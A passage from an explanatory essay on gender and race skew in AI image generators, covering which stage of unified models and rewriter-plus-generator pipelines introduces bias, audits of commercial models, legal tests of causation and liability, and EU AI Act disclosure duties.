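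Separating the two sources would take controlled training. Researchers could start from a language model that has never produced a picture, then train one copy on captioned pictures with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation and another on ordinary captioned pictures. If the first copy's pictures were still skewed, the share of men in its training pictures could not be the cause, and the text would be a much more likely source.

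### Partial alignment

Liu and colleagues also tested the models' written answers. They gave each model a blank image and asked for the gender of someone in a given occupation, with "male", "female" and "unknown" as the options, collecting 100 answers per question. Janus often declined to choose, yet its pictures were heavily skewed. They call this mismatch between a model's answers and its pictures partial alignment.

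Partial alignment may be less common than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract describes the bias in understanding as minimal, but the discussion reports that most of the models showed a pronounced bias in their answers too, and it names only Janus as an example of partial alignment. A model that declines to answer may also still have the association. Developers often train models to avoid guessing people's gender in conversation, and that training need not affect how the models draw.

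Janus's design may contribute to the difference in its answers. According to *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), a study of unified models, Janus uses one encoder to interpret images and another to generate them, but the same central network for both tasks. VILA-U uses a single system for both. However, a blank image gives Janus's interpretation encoder almost no information, so the difference more likely arose in the shared network or in how the developers trained it to respond.

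A training experiment on VILA-U gives better evidence that the two abilities are separate. Liu and colleagues used FLUX.1 to make pictures of people in many occupations, with equal numbers from each group. They trained one version of VILA-U to label these pictures and another to draw them from neutral prompts. The table shows how their debiasing methods affected gender bias.

| Method | Gender skew | Race skew |
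|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| Asking for diversity in the prompt | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Training to label balanced pictures | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Training to draw balanced pictures | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Training to draw, then a balance penalty | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Training VILA-U to draw the pictures removed most of the gender skew in its images, but training it to label them hardly changed the skew. A model can recognise men and women equally well without drawing them equally often, just as a person who can identify every bird in a guidebook might still draw a sparrow when asked for "a bird". Correcting the gender skew left race as uneven as before, so each trait seems to need its own correction.

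The balance penalty in the last row is Liu and colleagues' main technical contribution. It compares the odds that the model assigns to a picture of a man and a picture of a woman for the same neutral prompt:

penalty = log [ 1 + (σ(log OR) − ½)² ]

OR is the ratio of the two odds, and σ converts its logarithm into a number between 0 and 1. When both pictures are equally likely under the model, OR is 1, σ gives ½ and the penalty is zero. The penalty grows as either picture becomes more likely than the other. In this experiment, it lowered the gender skew by only 0.02 more than ordinary training did, so nearly all of the improvement came from the balanced pictures.

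### Other unified models, other sources

Later work suggests that the source of the skew varies between unified models. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested seven of them on 52 occupations, again with 160 pictures each, and used the same prompts and classifier to test three models that only generate images. On a scale where higher values mean a more uneven split, gender skew was 0.75–0.98 for the unified models and 0.58–0.74 for the other three.

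The two groups' ranges almost meet, with Bagel, the most balanced unified model, at 0.748 and FLUX.1-dev at 0.737. The lowest score, 0.577, belonged to LlamaGen, which also builds pictures token by token but isn't a unified model, so drawing with tokens doesn't by itself make a model more skewed. Differences in training data could explain the gap between the groups, as they could for Park and colleagues' eight models.

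BLIP3-o is a clearer case of partial alignment than Janus. Its accuracy at identifying the occupation of a person in a photograph differed by only about 4 points between demographic groups, but the pictures it generated had the highest gender skew of all ten models, at 0.978. These are very different tasks, because a model can recognise a female mechanic and still associate the job with men.

Zhao and colleagues then examined BLIP3-o, which is labelled a unified model but has separate parts. A language model produces an embedding, a projection layer converts it for the diffusion model, and the diffusion model draws the picture. The language model produced nearly the same embedding each time for a given request, with a consistency of about 0.97. The projection layer then enlarged the differences between groups, with a distortion of about 1.4. They concluded that the bias grew in the projection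 layer.

In Harmon, another unified model, they found that the projection layer slightly reduced the bias. Most of the increase in bias came later, in the image generator's first ten steps. Each step depends on the ones before it, so a small early lean towards one gender can grow quickly. Liu and colleagues' term "language model" would not describe either source well.

Distances measured in different parts of a model may not be comparable, as with CLIP and the denoising network. Zhao and colleagues also measured the parts without replacing any of them. They could test their conclusion about BLIP3-o by retraining only the projection layer on balanced data and counting the men and women in its images again, although even a large improvement might come from the layer compensating for bias in another part.

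### When auditors lost the rewritten prompt

Researchers can measure what passes from one part to the next in open models like BLIP3-o, but users of commercial products can't. When OpenAI replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with native image generation in March 2025, auditors lost access to rewritten prompts like those Spennemann had copied from the image panel.

Without those prompts, an auditor cannot do paired coding and can measure only the overall mix of people for each request. Spennemann suggests using the older pictures and prompts as a baseline for newer models. This comparison can show whether the mix has changed, but not which part of the new model caused the change.

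Developers have somewhat more access because they can retrieve the revised prompt when a general GPT model passes a request to a GPT Image model. But if the picture shows a man and the revised prompt didn't add him, that detail came from somewhere inside the image model. A single commercial model may now combine the roles that researchers could separate in Stable Diffusion.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026), the largest recent audit of two such products, had to treat them as black boxes. It used OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image to generate 3,200 photorealistic pictures, 400 per model for each of four prompts that most people would consider interchangeable. The table shows the percentage of men.

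| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| an individual | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| a person | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| someone | 27.5 | 0.5 |

With 400 pictures per prompt, chance can't explain these differences. An auditor who tested GPT Image 1.5 only with "someone" would conclude that it favours women. For the same reason, Gupta and Brown could learn little about GPT-image-1, an earlier OpenAI model, from a single phrasing.

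The two models gave similar results on race. The classifier, DeepFace, labelled 96.4% of the people as white and labelled no one in Gemini's images as Black or Asian. Gupta and Brown used the same classifier on images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, and it labelled 59.1% of the people as white, though their prompts named occupations.

Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier surplus of men, while GPT Image 1.5 may follow its training data more closely. The first explanation doesn't fit the pictures especially well. A correction meant to increase variety would probably affect ethnicity too, but Gemini's people were nearly all white women, and the average apparent age was 26.5. If the second explanation is right, there must still be a reason why "someone" and "a human being" differ by more than 70 points in the same model. The two phrases might appear in captions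 for different kinds of people, or a hidden revision of the prompt might change them in different ways. Balestri's data contain only the requests and the pictures, which isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

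## Who is responsible when several stages contribute

An auditor with complete data on every stage would still have to decide what "to blame" means. The term could apply to the stage that introduced the skew, the stage that increased it, the company that could most easily have prevented it, or the company that had a duty to prevent it.

In an invented example, a developer builds an app for making school posters, using a rewriter from one company and an image generator from another. A user asks for "a school principal", and the rewriter changes this to "a school principal with a commanding gaze in a bright corridor". The new text doesn't mention gender, but the generator has learned to associate "commanding" with men. The table compares the share of men in the pictures with the share an unbiased generator would draw.

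| | With "commanding gaze" | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The app's generator | 90% | 50% |
| Unbiased generator | 50% | 50% |

The app's pictures are therefore 40 points away from an even split.

### Four kinds of blame

The rewriter acted first, by adding a phrase with the word "commanding" that the user hadn't asked for. An auditor who checked the text for stated traits such as gender would find none, and would say that the generator introduced the skew, because the men first appear in its pictures. Both descriptions are accurate. The generator had already learned to associate "commanding" with men during training.

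To say that the generator made a skew larger, the auditor has to find a skew in the text. The auditor could show people the rewritten prompt and ask whether they imagine a man or a woman. If 60% imagine a man, the text leans towards men by 10 points and the generator has quadrupled that to 40. If the answers split evenly, the generator created all 40 points. But the result would depend on who the readers are, because they have stereotypes of their own.

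The language-model company could probably remove the phrase in an afternoon by editing the system prompt, whereas the image-model company might have to retrain its model. But the edit would fix only one phrase in one product, while retraining could help everyone who uses the image model. A company also has to know about a problem to prevent it. Only the app developer is sure to have both the user's request and the pictures; the language-model company may never see the pictures, and the image-model company may never see the request.

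Responsibility depends on laws, contracts and promises as well as on causes. The percentages in the table would be the same whether or not the image-model company had warned its customers that words about authority tend to produce men. But most people would blame the app developer if it had ignored such a warning, and the image-model company if it had known about the problem and said nothing.

### Where "but for" reasoning fails

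A common legal test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's action. In the poster app, deleting the phrase removes the whole 40-point skew, and so does replacing the generator with an unbiased one. By this test, each company caused all 40 points, so the test can't divide the skew between them. A swap test does give each company a share, but the shares depend on the order of the swaps.

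The opposite problem arises when both stages would have produced the result. Suppose the rewriter always writes "a man", and the generator follows the text but would draw 90% men if the text left gender open. Every picture shows a man, a skew of 50 points. Deleting "a man" would reduce the skew by only 10 points, and switching to an unbiased generator that follows the text would not reduce it. The test therefore attributes 10 points to the rewriter and none to the generator, leaving 40 points unexplained.

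Legal theorists have proposed a different test for such cases, the NESS test. It counts a factor as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Here, the rewriter's words "a man" and a generator that follows the text were together sufficient to produce the skew, so the rewriter's words were a cause. The generator's default was not, because the text never left gender open. But if a developer deletes "a man", the default will still skew the images.

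Responsibility is even harder to assign for a single picture. Assuming that the phrase never turns a man into a woman, 50 of every 90 men that the poster app draws would have been men without it. The chance that the phrase made a particular principal male is therefore 40 in 90, or 44%. A court that required the phrase to be more likely than not the cause would reject the claim for every picture, although the phrase clearly changes the overall mix. Someone who controls the random seed could get better evidence about a particular picture by generating it again with the same seed but without the phrase.

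### Adding a stereotype or leaving a gap

In spring 2024, Baum and Villasenor asked DALL·E 3 for 20 pictures of "a successful person" (*Rendering misrepresentation*, 2024). All 20 people appeared to be young white men, but none of the rewritten prompts mentioned gender, age or ethnicity. Baum and Villasenor concluded that these stereotypes came from the image generator. But the one rewritten prompt they reproduce mentions a "tailored suit", and all seven prompts with a tailored suit in Spennemann's audit produced images of men, so the rewritten prompts may have contributed to the gender skew.

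The rewriter seems to have left ethnicity unspecified, so the generator filled it in. There is a good case for holding OpenAI responsible for that omission, because it knew about the generator's defaults and had designed the rewriter partly to correct them. In the same tests, the rewriter asked for a "diverse group" when the request was for "a group of rich people", but not when it was for "rich people", so the correction missed some requests that needed it. The rewriter did not generally leave details to the generator, since it described the successful person's watch and briefcase.

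Courts have sometimes held companies responsible for failing to act. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024), a legal analysis of biased AI output, describes a German ruling on Google's autocomplete suggestions. The court held that a search company could be liable for suggestions that violate someone's rights if it failed to take reasonable measures. The ruling protects real people's reputations and doesn't cover generated images of fictional people, but it does require a company to act once it knows of a violation.

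One argument against expecting the rewriter to correct the skew is that a text that specifies no gender or ethnicity favours nobody. The skew comes from the generator's default, and a company that sells only a rewriter may not know which generator will receive the text. Users may also be better off if the system leaves their wording alone, as people trying to copy a picture were in the trial by Jahani and colleagues.

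Another objection is that the images can be inaccurate, as when Gemini depicted Nazi soldiers as Black. In a less extreme example, Baum and Villasenor say that realistic street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should show the mix of people typical of each city.

These objections are strong in some cases and weak in others. Historical accuracy is a reason not to vary the ethnicity of a medieval English king, but no such fact determines what a successful person looks like. Not knowing how the generator behaves may excuse a company that sells a rewriter separately, but not OpenAI, which made both. Leaving a trait unspecified seems blameworthy when the developer knows that the generator's default is lopsided and neither the request nor the setting determines the trait.

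Even if the rewriter's developer is responsible for correcting a skew, that doesn't make the rewriter its source. Baum and Villasenor got more varied pictures by adding "diverse and representative" to their prompts, but they saw the default as the underlying problem. A successful fix shows who could have prevented the skew, and being able to prevent it may be enough to create a duty to do so.

### One vendor or several

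When one company makes every part of an image generator, its customers don't need to know which part introduced a bias. OpenAI supplied both ChatGPT and DALL·E 3, so it was responsible for the pictures whichever model caused the bias. The source of the bias matters mainly to the engineers who have to fix it.

A developer who combines models from several companies has a harder problem, because each part can pass its own test. In the poster app, an auditor would find no gendered words in the rewritten prompts and an even gender split when testing the generator with "a school principal". The skew appears only when the two work together, so someone has to test the combination.

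*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) warns of a similar gap between common tests and the aims of regulation, which can lead an evaluator to approve a system that discriminates in use. The app developer is best placed to run the combined test but may be unable to fix either model. If the generator is a free download, the developer may have no contract under which to demand a fix.

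### Liability for discrimination

Hacker and colleagues write that EU discrimination law places liability mainly on the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The victim doesn't have to prove intent or negligence, and the deployer can't escape liability by blaming the software. Hacker and colleagues argue that the developer should be liable too, because it also profits and often caused the problem through its training data or settings. The victim could then sue either company for the full amount, and the one that paid could recover a share from the other, based on their contract or degree of fault.

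This would spare victims from analyzing the system stage by stage. The companies would still have to do so to divide the costs, unless a contract had already set each company's share.

For most skewed pictures, though, no one would have to pay damages. A claimant generally has to show a particular disadvantage, such as a refused loan, and it is hard to prove that pictures of male chief executives led to a hiring decision. Hacker and colleagues conclude that current discrimination law generally does not prohibit unbalanced pictures. They want to extend it to less tangible harms, and cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 case in which the US Supreme Court found segregated schools unequal even if their buildings and teachers' salaries matched. If a skew did count as discrimination, they would not accept the excuse that the training data reflected society. The developer would at least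 have to make reasonable efforts to vary the output.

*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) identifies a more basic difficulty, which is that discrimination law compares a practice with a neutral baseline and assumes that a specific entity made a specific decision. In the poster app, nobody decided to draw men, and people can reasonably disagree about whether the baseline should be equal shares of men and women or the actual share of principals who are men.

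A similar question about developers has come up in the United States. Hacker and colleagues note that in 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, argued that the software company Workday should face a rejected applicant's claim over its hiring tools.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places its strictest duties on high-risk uses. Examples in the European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, include scoring exams and sorting job applications. Making posters is not a high-risk use. The Act's rule on bias in training data applies only to high-risk systems, and Hacker and colleagues want to extend it to general-purpose models. According to *Generative AI and Non-discrimination Law in the EU* (2025), the EU's discrimination rules tend not to cover generative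 AI, and its generative AI rules tend not to cover discrimination.

The Act does require companies to pass information along the chain. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a text-to-image model usually counts as a general-purpose model if its training took more than 10²³ calculations. The provider is the company that puts the model on the market under its own name. It must give documents about the model's capabilities, limitations and training data to developers who build on the model. Some free open-source models are exempt.

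The poster app's developer could therefore expect documents from both suppliers if their models are large enough. But the FAQ mentions no specific duty to count the men and women in a model's pictures. The developer would learn what the image model associates with "commanding" only if the company that made it had tested for such associations and chosen to list them as a limitation.

A developer who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. Editing a system prompt, which is how OpenAI tried to correct DALL·E 3's defaults, uses no training compute. A company that builds its own model into a product has the duties for both the model and the finished system, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. When different companies supply the parts, the model's provider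 keeps the duties for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market.

The rules for high-risk systems come closer to what the poster app's developer needs. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, as amended in 2026, a developer who puts an existing system to a high-risk use becomes the provider. The original provider must then disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. Component suppliers must also agree in writing to provide the necessary information and access. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) cautions that real value chains are often far more complex than the Act's roles.

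According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the amendments also let developers process sensitive personal data, such as people's ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help a company check the mix of people in its training photographs, but this provision does not require it to do so.

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The office has also opened a reporting channel that companies building on other companies' models can use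 if they can't get the required documents. However, models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### Leaving it to the user

Spennemann advises users to state the gender, age and ethnicity they want. This makes sense for someone who needs one particular picture, at least for gender, which DALL·E 3 nearly always drew as specified. It was much less reliable with age. In a chained pipeline, the rewriter may also change the user's words.

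Advising users to specify traits works less well as a general remedy. A skew becomes visible only across many pictures, and most users see only a few. Spennemann makes the same point about the testers OpenAI hired before release, who may have missed the pattern because they made too few pictures from the same prompt. OpenAI could have generated thousands. Specifying traits also leaves the default unchanged for everyone who doesn't know about it, and users who always specify the same kind of person will reproduce their own stereotypes.

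Naming a group in the prompt can bring in another stereotype. De Groote and Riccio call these added stereotypes "secondary biases" in *Artists' Strategies to Circumvent Representational Biases and Censorship in Text-to-Image Generation*, a study of ten artists using Stable Diffusion 3. One artist asked for a female AI researcher and kept getting polished young white women in bright offices. Adding "Japanese" changed the woman, but it also seemed to be dark outside the office, which the artist connected with a stereotype about overwork. When another artist asked for a tired café owner, the blonde women in the images often smiled anyway, while the Gambian and Latin American women looked serious and absorbed in their work.

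Each artist could make at most ten pictures, so chance may explain some of these differences. The study is better evidence of the work involved, as the artists had to reword their requests repeatedly. Someone who wants a young white woman in an office can accept the first picture, so this extra work falls on people who want a picture of almost anyone else.

Spennemann also suggests that the software could show a picture of a man and a picture of a woman side by side. That would take little effort from the user, but it doesn't extend well to other traits, since two genders, three age groups and four ethnic groups make 24 combinations. Hacker and colleagues propose that the law could make providers let deployers choose how inclusive the output should be, above a required minimum. The school could then set a policy once instead of leaving the choice to each teacher who makes a poster.

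### What outsiders would need to see

Outsiders can't hold a company to any of these duties without evidence. The table lists four kinds of evidence a company could provide and what each would leave unclear.

| Disclosure | What an auditor could check | What would remain unclear |
|---|---|---|
| The rewritten prompt for every picture | Whether the rewriter stated the trait | The effect of implied cues |
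| The system prompt, with the date of each change | Whether the developer asked for the trait | How the language model responds to the instructions |
| A switch that turns rewriting off | How much rewriting changes the mix of people | Which words caused the change |
| A way to submit exact text to the generator | The effect of a single word, such as "commanding" | Which part of the generator responds to it |

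The switch has to be built into the software rather than relying on an instruction to GPT-4, which often changed prompts that Jahani and colleagues had told it to leave alone. Auditors would also need fixed model versions, because a company could otherwise replace the image model between the two halves of a test.

OpenAI already gives developers some of this, but people using an ordinary app often can't read the rewritten prompt or turn rewriting off. The documents that the AI Act requires for general-purpose models go to authorities and to companies that build on the models, while the public gets only a summary of the training content.

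Companies may object that publishing a system prompt would expose trade secrets or help people get around safety rules. They could publish only the instructions about how to depict people, or show the full text to independent auditors. Secrecy is harder to justify for rewritten prompts, because each one describes a picture the user already has.
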